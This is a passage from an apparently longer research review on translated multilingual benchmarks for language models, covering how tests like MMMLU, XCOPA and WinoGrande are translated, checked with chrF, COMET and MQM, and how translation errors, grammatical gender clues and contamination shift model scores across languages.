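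Longer reasoning also raises scores without new data or further training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has three settings for how much it reasons before it answers. Its Yoruba score on MMMLU rose from 49.7 at the lowest setting to 62.4 at the highest, while its French score rose only five points. A company that improves reasoning to get better results on mathematics in English may therefore also narrow the gap between Yoruba and languages like French, without intending to.

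Some larger jumps are harder to explain. OpenAI's 2024 report on GPT-4o includes results from an easy American science exam in five African languages. GPT-4 scored about 30% in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho and Yoruba, which is close to chance. GPT-4o scored between 66% and 75%. OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o and may have added training text. It also worked with outside researchers on these tests, so the tests could have guided development before they were made public.

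A fair test of the benchmark's effect would compare the languages it covers with similar languages it leaves out. Let T₁ and T₂ be the average scores of the covered languages before and after publication, and U₁ and U₂ those of the others. The estimated effect is (T₂ − T₁) − (U₂ − U₁). General progress raises both groups' scores and cancels out, provided that the two groups would have improved at the same rate without the benchmark.

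Anthropic's and OpenAI's tables can't be used for this comparison because they list only languages in the test. Scores from *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) allow a rough version, though the study was not designed for it. It tested GPT-4o, released a few months before MMMLU, and GPT-5, released almost a year after MMMLU. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. All the scores are multiples of 1/187, so there were evidently 187 questions per language.

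| Language | In MMMLU? | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | yes | 62.6% | 71.1% | 16 |
| Yoruba | yes | 40.6% | 52.4% | 22 |
| Wolof | no | 25.7% | 36.9% | 21 |
| Zulu | no | 55.1% | 65.8% | 20 |

Swahili and Yoruba gained 19 correct answers on average, and Wolof and Zulu gained 20.5. The estimated effect of MMMLU is therefore −1.5 questions, or about −0.8 percentage points, which is practically zero. The English score didn't change.

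This result counts against a large effect on these models, but it can't rule out a moderate one. With 187 questions, chance alone could move a single language's gain by up to about 10 points either way. The comparison also covers only two languages in each group and models from one developer. Wolof and Zulu were not truly untested, since both are in FLORES-200 and IrokoBench. If those benchmarks helped them as much as MMMLU helped Yoruba, the comparison would show no difference even though all the benchmarks had helped.

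*M-GATE* (2026) has the same limitation. It measured how well models translate difficult sentences, including in several languages that MMMLU doesn't cover. Between GPT-5 and the highest setting of GPT-5.5, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.58 to 0.77 for Tigrinya, from 0.50 to 0.64 for Quechua and from 0.52 to 0.65 for Fijian. MMMLU can't have directly caused these gains, since it doesn't include the three languages, but FLORES-200 does. FLORES-200 also includes Kinyarwanda and Maltese, whose scores stayed about level.

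Another problem is that OpenAI may have picked Yoruba and Swahili for MMMLU because it already planned to improve them. Their scores would then rise faster than those of other languages even without a published test. Researchers could avoid this by translating a test into 40 similar languages, publishing 20 chosen at random and keeping the others private for a few years. The private translations would have to stay off the internet, and speakers of those languages would have to wait for a public test.

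### Training to the test

Once a benchmark score matters, developers may raise it without making the model more useful. The crudest way is to train on the benchmark's questions, which can also happen by accident when a web crawl picks them up. Uppadhyay and colleagues call this contamination and looked for it in nine datasets and seven recent models. One of their methods compares a model's score on the original questions with its score on nine paraphrased versions, because a model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording.

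On MGSM, a translated set of school mathematics problems, 45.5% of model-language pairs showed signs of memorisation, compared with 21.0% on AfriMGSM, a similar test in African languages, and only 2.0% on MMMLU. So there is little sign that memorised wording explains the rise in Yoruba. But the check is less reliable in low-resource languages, because it depends on paraphrases written by another model, which writes worse ones in those languages. It may also miss a model that learned the answers from the English original. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite work by Yao and colleagues in which models trained on an English test scored too high on its translations as well.

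*MGSM-Pro* (2026) used another check, changing details of the mathematics problems. In Yoruba, gpt-oss-20b solved 52.0% of the original problems, 50.6% with different names and 39.8% with different numbers. Gpt-oss-120b fell from 76.2% to 66.1% when the numbers changed. Such drops could come from memorised answers or from new numbers that make the sums harder. In either case, the score on the original problems overstates how reliably these models can do school mathematics in Yoruba.

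A developer can also neglect whatever the test leaves out. MMMLU has only multiple-choice questions, so a company could raise its score by improving only its model's reading and reasoning. That would be much less useful to a Yoruba speaker who wants help writing a letter.

### Translation quality as a first measure

If even a translated test is too expensive for most languages, a developer might start by measuring how well the model translates. Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, propose using translation quality as a first estimate of a model's general ability in a language. The model translates English sentences from FLORES-200 or a similar set, and a program scores the results against human translations, so no one has to write or translate exam questions.

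They tried this with 14 open models, seven ways of scoring translations and nine benchmarks. For each model, they computed Pearson's correlation between the translation scores and the benchmark scores across languages, which measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model that is their main example, the median correlation was between 0.87 and 0.91 with three scoring programs that are neural networks, and 0.79 with BLEU, an older method that counts matching sequences of words. With one of the neural programs, the correlation between translation scores and Belebele reading scores was 0.936 across 115 languages.

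Some of this agreement comes from shared material. Belebele takes its reading passages from FLORES-200, so the two tests share some text. Two other benchmarks in the study are machine translations. If software translates badly into a language, the questions in that language are likely to be faulty, so benchmark scores and a model's own translations can both suffer for the same reason. The correlation was weaker for mathematics, at 0.72, and weakest for INCLUDE, at 0.62. INCLUDE tests knowledge in its local setting, with questions from places where people speak the language, so translation quality seems to predict results on translated tests better than on local ones.

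Several of the other correlations rest on very few languages, some on only three. The scoring programs can also fail in the languages where a cheap measure would be most useful, as COMET did with Fongbe. Issaka and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and recommend translation scores only for screening. A developer would first test the model's translation into every available language, then pay for fuller tests in those where it scores poorly or will do important work.

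This is a sensible use of a small budget, and for languages in FLORES-200 the human translations already exist. The sets Issaka and colleagues used cover only about 200 languages. They suggest that the method could extend to thousands, but someone who knows each additional language would first have to translate several hundred sentences by hand.

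## How is a translated benchmark made and checked?

A translated test item must keep the same correct option as the original, and a model should still need the same ability to find it. A careful team first cleans the English items and replaces those that won't make sense elsewhere. It then translates them, checks that nothing is missing and compares the meaning with the original. Finally, it asks speakers of the target language to correct the translation and publishes the test with a version number and a list of known faults. Many teams skip some of these steps. Ingimundarson and colleagues examined machine-translated tests for Icelandic and found an assessment of translation quality for only one of them.

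### Three tests that people translated

The older multilingual tests relied on human translators. *XNLI* (2018) tests whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its makers collected 7,500 new examples in English and hired professionals to translate them. They chose translation so that the versions would be comparable and so that they could keep using English writers they already trusted. According to *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), the finished set has 112,500 examples in 15 languages, including Swahili and Urdu.

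For *XCOPA*, Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues (2020) translated 600 short items about everyday cause and effect into 11 languages, including Quechua and Haitian Creole. In one item, a girl finds a bug in her cereal, and the model must decide whether she then pours milk into the bowl or loses her appetite. A trial with cheap online workers had produced poor translations, so the researchers hired one carefully chosen translator per language. Each translator answered the English item first, then translated it so that the same answer stayed correct. This gave 11 independent answers to every item, which exposed the ambiguous ones. Each language cost only £180 to £300 (12 to 20 hours at £15 an hour), partly because an item is just three short sentences.

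*The Belebele Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023) covers 122 language variants. Its 900 English reading questions are about passages from FLORES-200, which already existed in most of these languages. The team improved the questions over five rounds and, in the last round, removed about 20% that looked too easy to answer by simple tricks. On the final set, a program given each text's words without their order scored 28%, against 25% for guessing. Translators saw the translated passage while they worked so that the question would match it, even though this could make the wording less natural. A second person proofread everything, and nobody used machine translation. The Icelandic version still has the item in which the country Turkey became a bird, so human translations need checking too.

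### Preparing the English items

Translation carries over any faults in the original. WinoGrande, an English test of common sense, consists of sentences with a blank and two nouns or names that could fill it. Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025) translated 1,767 of these items into Estonian in *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* and found that 89 were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Four open models averaged 56.5% on the English originals of those 89, little better than guessing, which supports the translators' judgment.

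Other items are sound but depend on local knowledge. In one WinoGrande item, Samantha lives in the city and Patricia in the desert, and the task is to decide which of them is used to seeing a cactus in the yard. In the Estonian version, the women live on the mainland and on an island, and the plant is a juniper, which Estonians associate with their islands. Ojastu and colleagues adapted 53 items in this way and gave people Estonian names throughout. For foreign concepts, the XCOPA translators preferred a paraphrase, then a similar local concept, and only then a borrowed word. A tap became a pipe in Tamil and Haitian Creole. "Bowling ball" had no good substitute in Tamil, so the translator wrote the English words in Tamil letters.

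Such changes make a test fairer to speakers but harder to compare with the original. A model that knows about cacti but not about Estonian junipers will lose a point no matter how good its Estonian is. The share of items affected depends on the target culture. Ojastu and colleagues adapted 3% of WinoGrande for Estonia. They cite a study in which Alhanai and colleagues examined translations into 11 African languages and judged 20.6% of the items culturally inappropriate.

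### When grammar gives away the answer

Some items no longer test what they were designed to test, even in a perfect translation. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", for example, a model must identify what "it" refers to. English grammar allows either noun, so the model has to rely on the fact that large things don't fit into small ones. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Researchers call such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd.

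In German, *die Trophäe* (trophy) is feminine and *der Koffer* (suitcase) is masculine, so a translator must write *sie* for "it" if the trophy is too large and *er* if the suitcase is too small. A model can match *sie* to the only feminine noun in the sentence without using any knowledge of trophies or suitcases, so the item now tests German gender.

If the translator picks the wrong pronoun, the answer key becomes wrong too. Davis (2016), in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, proposed using such sentences to test translation software, because choosing the pronoun requires understanding the situation. In a follow-up with the same title, Davis (2020) tested Google Translate and DeepL on 37 pairs. Both translated "it" into French as *il*, meaning the trophy, whether the last word was "large" or "small", so in the second translation the trophy was too small. Google Translate used the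 same pronoun in both sentences of 33 pairs, and DeepL did so in 32. Translation software has improved a great deal since 2020, but a correct pronoun still reveals the answer.

A good translator can often avoid the problem by choosing nouns of the same gender. German has another word for a trophy, *der Pokal*, which is masculine like *der Koffer* (suitcase), so *er* is as ambiguous as the English "it". Petersen and Spalek (2025), in *A German WSC dataset comparing coreference resolution by humans and machines*, took the opposite approach. They removed the pronoun and had people and models choose between *er*, *sie* and *es*. This requires two nouns of different gender, so in one item they replaced the fire brigade with an ambulance, because the German words for "fire brigade" and "police" are both feminine.

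WinoGrande uses a blank instead of a pronoun, but other words can still give the answer away. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) gives an example from an earlier Ukrainian translation, in which people worry that wine will spoil the bed and the blanket, but one escapes damage. The Ukrainian verb had the neuter form *bulo* ("was"), which agrees with the word for bed but not the one for blanket. The paper's own translation prints all the possible verb endings in brackets, which hides the clue but makes the sentence look like an official form.

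Languages without grammatical gender have similar problems. In an Estonian machine translation about a girl who ate beans and meat, the verb for "made her full" was singular, so only "meat" could be its subject. Ojastu and colleagues reworded it to say she became full "from" one of the two, which works with either noun.

### Options that no longer fit the sentence

A different fault arises when software translates the options separately from the question. Estonian nouns have 14 cases, and the right form depends on the rest of the sentence. In one WinoGrande item, somebody spills water and jelly on a remote control, and it becomes sticky because of one of them. The options are "water" and "jelly". The Estonian word for "because of", *tõttu*, requires "water" to take the form *vee*. The software used the dictionary form, *vesi*, and made the same mistake with "jelly", so neither option was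 grammatical. If only one option had been grammatical, that would have been a hint to choose it, whether or not it was correct.

HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short description, is especially prone to this. In a Ukrainian example from Yukhymenko and colleagues, a description of a high jump breaks off after "We". Three of the four endings begin with "see", but the correct one begins with "then we see", so it reads "We then we see" and looks wrong.

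The remedy is to translate the whole item in one request. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, 2026) describes a procedure that does this for Indian languages. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, an Indian research group, also wrote separate instructions for each benchmark, because general ones had led to faulty items. For example, if a translation drops the word "except" from a question, a wrong option becomes right. A genetics question with the options R, rr, Rr and RR stops making sense in a script without capital letters. Some strong models also corrected mistakes in the English original without being asked, so the two versions no longer matched.

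Detailed instructions help, but they don't prevent all translation errors. When Ojastu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a short prompt, it changed the meaning of 15.2% of the comparable Estonian items. With long instructions and worked examples, the newer GPT-4.1 still changed the meaning of 11.8%.

### Making several translations and choosing between them

Yukhymenko and colleagues tried to improve translation quality without human translators by having a language model produce several translations and compare them. Their system offers four translation methods.

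The simplest method is a self-check, in which the model translates an item once and then, in a new conversation, looks for mistakes and corrects them. A model asked to find mistakes may also change things that were right. In best-of-N, the model produces several translations, such as five, with a setting that makes them vary. It then marks each from 1 to 10, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. Models are poor at this marking and tend to give higher marks to versions that come early in the list.

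In the third method, Universal Self-Improvement (USI), the model reads all five candidates and combines their best parts into a new translation. This takes six requests per item. The new translation can keep a good word choice from an otherwise weak candidate, but it can also copy a candidate's mistake.

Translation Ranking (T-RANK) is meant to reduce the effect of candidate order on the choice of translation. The model ranks five candidates in five rounds, and the program shifts their positions each time so that every candidate appears once in every position. The model then looks at all five again and corrects the one with the best average rank. The method takes 11 requests per item. Order had a large effect on MMLU questions in Ukrainian, where candidates in the second position had an average rank of 2.06 and those in the last position 3.93. Without bias, both would average about 3. Yukhymenko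 and colleagues conclude that some bias remained despite the rotation.

The researchers used the system to translate four benchmarks into Ukrainian, Romanian, Slovak, Lithuanian, Bulgarian, Turkish, Greek and Estonian. USI produced most of these translations, and T-RANK produced only the MMLU versions in four languages. The researchers then tested four fairly small open models on both the new translations and earlier ones, most of which had been made automatically. On average, the models scored higher on the new translations.

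| Benchmark | Languages compared | Average gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 8 | 3.42 |
| ARC | 4 | 2.35 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 1.63 |
| MMLU | 7 | 0.94 |

### Do higher scores prove a better translation?

Yukhymenko and colleagues treat the higher scores as further evidence of quality. This is reasonable up to a point, because garbled questions push every model's score towards chance, and repairing them allows good models to score higher. But scores also rise when a translation gives away the answer, uses simpler words than the original or corrects an error in the original question. A better translation can also lower scores, since removing a gender clue should lower the score of a model that had relied on it.

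The WinoGrande results show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Guessing earns 50% on this test. Llama 3.1 8B did no better than guessing on the earlier automatic translations, scoring between 49.5% and 52.1% in all eight languages. On the new ones it scored between 52.7% and 61.6%. The new translations evidently helped the model, but the scores can't show whether the sentences were clearer or contained new clues.

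Bulgarian also had an earlier version of these tests, made with the help of professional translators. All four models scored 0.7 to 3.5 points higher on the earlier version of WinoGrande than on the new one. Yukhymenko and colleagues take this as a sign that some tests still need human help. By the same reasoning, their software produced better translations of ARC and HellaSwag, since scores were higher on the new versions. That is possible, but only Bulgarian speakers could confirm it.

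The other main evidence also comes from a language model. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the new Ukrainian MMLU with Global-MMLU and preferred the new version for 62% of the questions and the older one for 14%. A stronger test would be to have Ukrainian speakers choose without knowing which version was which.

### Checking that nothing is missing

A program can check that every item is complete before anyone judges the meaning. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) reports such a check of EU20, a set of five English benchmarks translated by DeepL into 20 European languages. The five are ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, the school mathematics test GSM8K, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

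Every answer key still pointed to the same option as in English. But 327 of the 10,042 HellaSwag items had empty options in at least one language, probably because DeepL could not handle endings that were only parts of sentences. The German version was missing 63 items. The examples placed before an ARC question in the prompt came from both the easy and the hard part of the test, while in the English version they came from the same part as the question. Thellmann and colleagues retranslated only the defective fields and logged each change.

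The scoring program also needs checking. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat examined IndicIFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions in Indian languages. Part of its scoring program was meant to count how often a letter appeared in an answer. If the letter was not in the Latin alphabet, the program replaced it with a random Latin one without warning and reported a normal-looking score. The error affected 379 items, and proofreading the questions would not have revealed it.

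### chrF, COMET and MQM

The oldest way to score a translation automatically is to compare it with one made by a person. chrF does this by comparing short sequences of characters. Its usual form is 5PR / (4P + R), where P is the share of sequences in the machine translation that also occur in the human one, and R is the share of sequences in the human translation that also occur in the machine one. If the machine translation has *vesi* where the human one has *vee*, and we count only pairs of letters, *vesi* contains *ve*, *es* and *si*, and *vee* contains *ve* and *ee*. One pair matches, so P is 1/3, R is 1/2 and the score is 5/11, or about 0.45. In practice, chrF averages over sequences of one to six characters.

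A method that counts only whole words would give *vesi* no credit, so chrF suits languages with many word endings. But chrF ignores meaning. A translation that leaves out "not" loses only a few letters, but the omission may make the correct answer wrong. chrF also needs a human translation for comparison, and a team that had one for its whole test would use that translation instead. chrF is therefore more useful for choosing translation software in advance, on a collection such as FLORES-200.

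COMET is a neural network that researchers trained on people's ratings of earlier translations. It takes the English text, the translation and, in some versions, a human translation, and predicts a rating, usually between 0 and 1. It agrees with human judgments better than chrF does. In Yukhymenko and colleagues' tests on a standard collection of Ukrainian texts, a single translation scored 0.827. The self-check lowered this to 0.821, and T-RANK raised it to 0.845. But COMET works less well on long texts, and it can't detect whether the options still fit the question.

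In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a reviewer marks each faulty stretch of text and gives it a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. An error is major if it damages the meaning and minor if readers can still understand the text. Yukhymenko and colleagues found a Ukrainian MMLU question that had "life cycle" instead of "lifespan", which would be a major accuracy error. The same translations also used the wrong preposition in "care for offspring", a minor fluency error. In a common scheme, a major error counts as five penalty points and a minor error as one. The list of errors is more useful than the total because it shows an editor what to fix. Trained reviewers are expensive, so researchers now often have language models mark the errors.

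### The audit of EU20

Thellmann and colleagues checked the EU20 translations with both COMET and MQM. For MQM, three language models marked errors independently, and an error counted only if at least two models marked the same kind in the same item.

| Benchmark | Typical COMET score, lowest to highest language | Items without errors | Accuracy errors that were major |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.97–0.98 | 72.6% | 73.9% |
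| MMLU | 0.83–0.94 | 66.3% | 81.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.79–0.92 | 65.2% | 75.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.80–0.90 | 56.7% | 83.4% |
| HellaSwag | 0.42–0.65 | 19.3% | 87.6% |

By both methods, HellaSwag is by far the worst and ARC the best. Thellmann and colleagues attribute this mainly to the type of task, since loosely worded endings are harder to translate than exam questions. Length probably explains much of it too, because HellaSwag items are about 4.15 times as long as ARC items. If ARC items were that long and had the same error rate per word, only about 26% would be error-free (0.726^4.15 ≈ 0.26), not far above HellaSwag's 19.3%. Either way, an editor with a limited budget should start with HellaSwag.

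Small differences in COMET scores are weak evidence that one translation is better than another. Thellmann and colleagues also used COMET, without human translations for comparison, to score MMLU in German, Spanish, French, Italian and Romanian. In all five languages, DeepL's uncorrected output scored slightly higher than Global-MMLU's human-edited translations. DeepL's output may really be better, because the editors started from Google's translations. But COMET may also give higher scores to wording typical of machine translation.

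### Why the tools are weakest for low-resource languages

The languages in EU20 all have a fair amount of text. Even among them, COMET scores were highest for German, Danish and Swedish and lowest for Latvian. The scores can't show whether the Latvian translations are worse or COMET is worse at judging Latvian.

For languages with much less text, the second explanation becomes more likely. COMET was trained on human ratings, which exist for few languages, and the Fongbe test showed how inaccurate its scores can be for a language it was not trained on. Similarly, a language model trained on little Fongbe may write a wrong word and, for the same reason, later fail to mark it as an error. A second model trained on much the same web text may miss it too, so agreement between models is weaker evidence of a correct translation than agreement between people.

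NVIDIA and AI4Bharat measured how often a language model's check of translated items is wrong. The model scored every item, and 89.8% passed at the first attempt. Only the marked errors in the rest were corrected, and 48.5% of those items then passed. Native speakers reviewed everything that still failed and a random 20% of what had passed. They rejected 26.9% of the passing items they reviewed. The model was also too strict at times, since 45.2% of the items that still failed needed no change.

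The results varied widely between languages, but they weren't consistently better for languages with more text. Reviewers judged 95.9% of the Nepali items valid, compared with 46.6% of the Tamil items and 49.2% of the Urdu items. Some reviewers may have been stricter than others. These figures show that an automatic check can miss many errors, but not that it misses more in the languages with the least data. The evidence for that comes from how developers train the tools and from failures such as the one in Fongbe.

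### Correction by speakers, and publication

Speakers can check a translated benchmark by taking the test themselves, as well as by comparing the translation with the English. Two people answered all the Estonian WinoGrande items and got 95% and 92% right, close to the 94% reported for people in English. One marked 22 items as impossible to answer and the other marked 106, with only eight in common, so a single reviewer's list of bad items is not very reliable.

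Petersen and Spalek had ten German speakers answer each of their 100 items. Half the items were machine translations that the researchers had corrected by hand, and the most common answer was right for all of them. The other half were uncorrected machine translations, and the most common answer was right for only 74% of them. Part of this difference comes from the English originals, since experts wrote those in the first group and online workers wrote those in the second. If most native speakers also get an item wrong, a model's wrong answer to it is not evidence that the model's German is bad.

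Speakers' time is limited, so most teams have them check only a sample, and then need to act on what they find. In the Indian project, about 95% of all items passed the automatic check, and speakers reviewed a fifth of those. If the unreviewed items had errors at the same rate as the sample (26.9%), roughly 20% of all items would still contain errors that no person had looked at (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.269 ≈ 0.20). NVIDIA and AI4Bharat included the reviewers' corrections in the published version, but those corrections did not change the items outside the sample.

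This is a good reason to publish known faults along with the test. Ojastu and colleagues marked the eight Estonian items that both people found impossible, and said they would release labels for the faulty English originals. Ponti and colleagues tagged the XCOPA items on which a translator disagreed with the majority. Researchers can then leave out the doubtful items and see whether the ranking of models changes.

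A version number matters for the same reason. After NVIDIA and AI4Bharat cleaned up MILU, a collection of questions from Indian exams, they released it as MILU-1.5. The three models they tried scored 1.4 to 1.6 points higher on the new version. A developer who compared an old score with a new one could mistake the difference for an improvement in the model.

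## How much do translation errors distort the scores?

Translation errors usually lower a model's score by a few percentage points, but the loss can be much larger in individual languages, and some errors raise scores instead. How much this matters depends on what the score is for. A developer choosing between two models that are ten points apart can tolerate many mistranslated questions, but errors in the test may be the only reason a model appears worse at French than at Swahili.

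### Correcting the questions and asking again

One way to measure the effect of translation errors is to find questions that a model gets right in English and wrong in translation, correct the translations and ask again. Plaza, Melero and colleagues (*Spanish and LLM Benchmarks*, 2024) did this with GPT-4 on 1,194 MMLU questions about philosophy, American foreign policy and miscellaneous knowledge. They translated the questions into Spanish with Microsoft's Azure Translator, which OpenAI had used for its multilingual tests of GPT-4. The model got 93 questions wrong in English and 141 in Spanish, a gap of 4.0 percentage points.

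GPT-4 answered 69 of the questions correctly in English but not in Spanish. Two experts found translation faults in 59 of these, and after correction GPT-4 got 34 right. If nothing else changed, the gap between its English and Spanish scores would shrink from 48 questions to 14, or 1.2 points. In one faulty item, the correct answer was the painter John Constable, whom the software had renamed Juan Alguacil (*alguacil* is a Spanish word for a constable). It left the other three artists' names in English, and GPT-4 chose Joshua Reynolds.

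Some questions can't be translated without losing their meaning. "American multiplication table" is an old phrase for the rapid growth of the population of the United States. Spanish has no equivalent, and the literal translation sounds like a question about arithmetic.

The corrected gap of 1.2 points is probably too small. Plaza and colleagues re-asked only the questions that GPT-4 had failed in Spanish, and its answers vary from one run to the next, so it would have got some of them right without any correction. Nobody looked for questions that GPT-4 had got right because of a bad translation. The result also depends on the translator. When ChatGPT translated the same questions, GPT-4 failed 57 in Spanish but not in English, and the experts found translation faults in only 25 of those. After the faults were corrected, GPT-4 answered 14 or 16 of the 25 correctly (the paper's figures are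 inconsistent).

Human translation can create false gaps too. MGSM is a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professionals translated from English into ten languages. Peter, Vilar and colleagues tested 11 models on it in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025). GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English, 95.2% in Swahili and only 80.0% in French. French has far more digital text than Swahili, so the researchers examined the test itself.

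Some of the problems no longer had the same answer after translation. In the German version, "every second glass costs only 60% of the price" had become "every further glass", and a question about how many girls were *not* in the scouts had lost its "not". The scoring program also caused errors because it assumed English number formats. It read 2.000, a French way of writing two thousand, as 2, and the French price 18,00 as 1800. It also failed to match Bengali digits with the answer key. Peter and colleagues corrected the questions and the program.

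| Model | Version of the test | English | French | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | original | 97.6 | 80.0 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 | corrected | 99.6 | 98.4 | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | original | 98.4 | 86.8 | 45.2 | 86.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | corrected | 100.0 | 98.0 | 91.2 | 91.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | original | 97.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 | 75.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | corrected | 99.6 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 81.2 |

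GPT-5's French score rose by 10 points when the program read French numbers properly and by another 8.4 with the corrected questions. Its English score rose by 2.0, so the gap between the two languages fell from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions. Gemma's Bengali score doubled, mainly because the program now recognised Bengali digits. But gpt-oss-20b still scored 18.4 points lower in Swahili than in English, down from 22.0, so the faults that Peter and colleagues repaired did not cause most of that gap.

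The corrected scores are probably somewhat too high. Peter and colleagues looked for questions that most strong models got wrong, had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate them, and kept revising until models could solve them. They also reworded 22 of the English questions. This procedure partly explains the scores close to 100%. Fixing the number formats doesn't inflate scores in this way, and it accounts for more than half of GPT-5's gain in French.

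A model can still answer a question correctly when the translation contains an error. One German problem had "Thursday" where the English had "Tuesday", which made the question wrong, but most models inferred the intended meaning and solved it. Counting errors can therefore overstate their effect on scores.

### Human and machine translations of the same test

Machine translation is cheap, so benchmark makers would like to know how well scores on machine-translated tests can substitute for scores on human-translated ones. Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, a study of 198 languages that used translations by Meta's NLLB model. They used four tests, each of which people had already translated into between 6 and 14 languages. They tested three multilingual models, XLM-R, BLOOMZ and Aya-101,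 on both the human and machine translations.

The average difference was small, but the paper reports it as less than 1.5 points in the introduction and about 2.6% in the results. The 108 pairs of scores in its main table differ by about 2.0 points on average if direction is ignored, and by only 0.3 if gains and losses cancel out.

Some individual differences were much larger. The table below shows results from XStoryCloze, in which a model chooses the more likely of two endings to a short story. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers on the human translation, then on the machine translation.

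| Language | XLM-R | BLOOMZ | Aya-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84 / 84 | 91 / 91 | 94 / 94 |
| Swahili | 75 / 76 | 79 / 79 | 93 / 89 |
| Russian | 84 / 85 | 73 / 73 | 90 / 82 |
| Basque | 79 / 79 | 84 / 78 | 83 / 75 |
| Burmese | 71 / 70 | 54 / 52 | 94 / 86 |

Aya's scores fell eight points in Burmese and Basque, but also in Russian, which has plenty of text. XLM-R's scores hardly fell on the same stories, so how much a poor translation lowers scores depends on the model as well as the language.

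Rajaee and colleagues tried to close such gaps by having another model, Gemma 3 27B, mark errors and then removing items with more than two major ones. This closed Aya's gap in Arabic but only an eighth of it in Burmese, and in Basque the gap more than doubled. Either Gemma missed the errors that mattered or something else caused much of the loss. Other evidence shows that machine translation into Basque can damage a test. *XNLIeu* (2024) describes a Basque version of XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Machine translation often changed the meaning of one of the sentences, and professional translators corrected this.

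Rajaee and colleagues also report high correlations between scores on the two kinds of translation. The introduction gives an average rank correlation of 0.95, but the ten figures in the results range from 0.77 to 0.99 and average 0.87. Each figure measures how closely the two translations agree on the order of languages within one model. The correlations therefore suggest that a machine-translated test can usually show whether Aya is better at Arabic than at Basque, but they don't measure whether it can show that Aya is better than BLOOMZ.

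Some of the agreement is also trivial, because a model that can't do the task scores close to chance on both versions. On XCOPA, where guessing earns 50%, BLOOMZ scored 51% on the human translation into Quechua and 52% on the machine translation. XLM-R's results are harder to explain, since it scored 49% on the human translation and 59% on the machine translation.

All three models are old, and so is the translator, which dates from 2022. Newer translation software makes fewer errors, but newer models may lose more points to the errors that remain, because they would otherwise answer nearly every question correctly.

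The choice of languages can distort an average more than translation does. On XCOPA, BLOOMZ averaged 63.0% in the low-resource languages of the original benchmark but 54.3% in all the low-resource languages that Rajaee and colleagues tested, a difference of 8.7 points. They report this as the largest difference, but their table shows one of 14.9 points for BLOOMZ on XStoryCloze. Aya, however, did slightly better in the wider set of languages on two of its three tests. Poorer translations may also explain part of BLOOMZ's drop.

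### Translations that raise scores

Besides giving away answers through grammar, translation can raise scores when a model is trained on translated text, because that training can make it better at translated tests in particular.

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, studied this effect with XNLI. Professional translators had translated the two sentences of each item separately, so if both English sentences contain "car", one Spanish translation may have *coche* and the other *auto*. This matters because models of the time used shared words as a sign that one sentence followed from the other. XLM-R answered "follows" for 32.4% of items in English but only 27.0% on average in the other languages, while the true share was 33.3% in every language. Part of the apparent gap between languages therefore came from translating the sentences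 separately.

The researchers then trained XLM-R on examples machine-translated into Finnish instead of the English originals. Its average score across the XNLI languages, which do not include Finnish, rose from 81.0% to 83.4%. To check whether the model had really improved, they had Spanish speakers write 2,490 new items in Spanish. On these, the score rose only from 81.0% to 81.1%. A developer who had only the translated test would have reported an improvement that Spanish speakers would probably not have noticed.

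They also had the new Spanish items translated into English, once by professionals and once by machine. XLM-R, trained on the original English examples, scored 77.5% on the professional version and 78.5% on the machine version. This is direct evidence that a better translation doesn't always lead to a higher score.

Artetxe and colleagues trained their models on examples of the task they tested, which chatbot developers do much less, so the size of the effect may be different today. But the cause remains, because training data still contain machine-translated text.

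### The cost of one error

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, estimated how much a translation error lowers scores on average. They used 651 items from EU20, a set of DeepL translations into European languages. Eight open models answered each item in English and in translation, except that one model had no results for the mathematics problems. Four language models marked the translation errors using the MQM scheme.

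Some of the errors in EU20 are serious. In a French medical question, a 14-year-old boy who has grown breasts becomes a female patient, which changes the diagnosis. In a Danish mathematics problem, a boy lives three kilometres from school instead of two miles. A Slovenian question has two identical options where the English has "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong".

Thellmann and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the chance of a correct answer from several conditions at once:

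Pr(y = 1) = σ(β_T·T + β_S·S + β_E·E + C)

Here y is 1 if a model answers the translated item correctly. T is 1 if the translation has at least one marked error, S is 1 if the English original already had a fault, and E is 1 if the same model answered the English version correctly. C is the sum of fixed amounts for the language, the benchmark and the model. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The β values are the weights of the conditions, fitted to the data.

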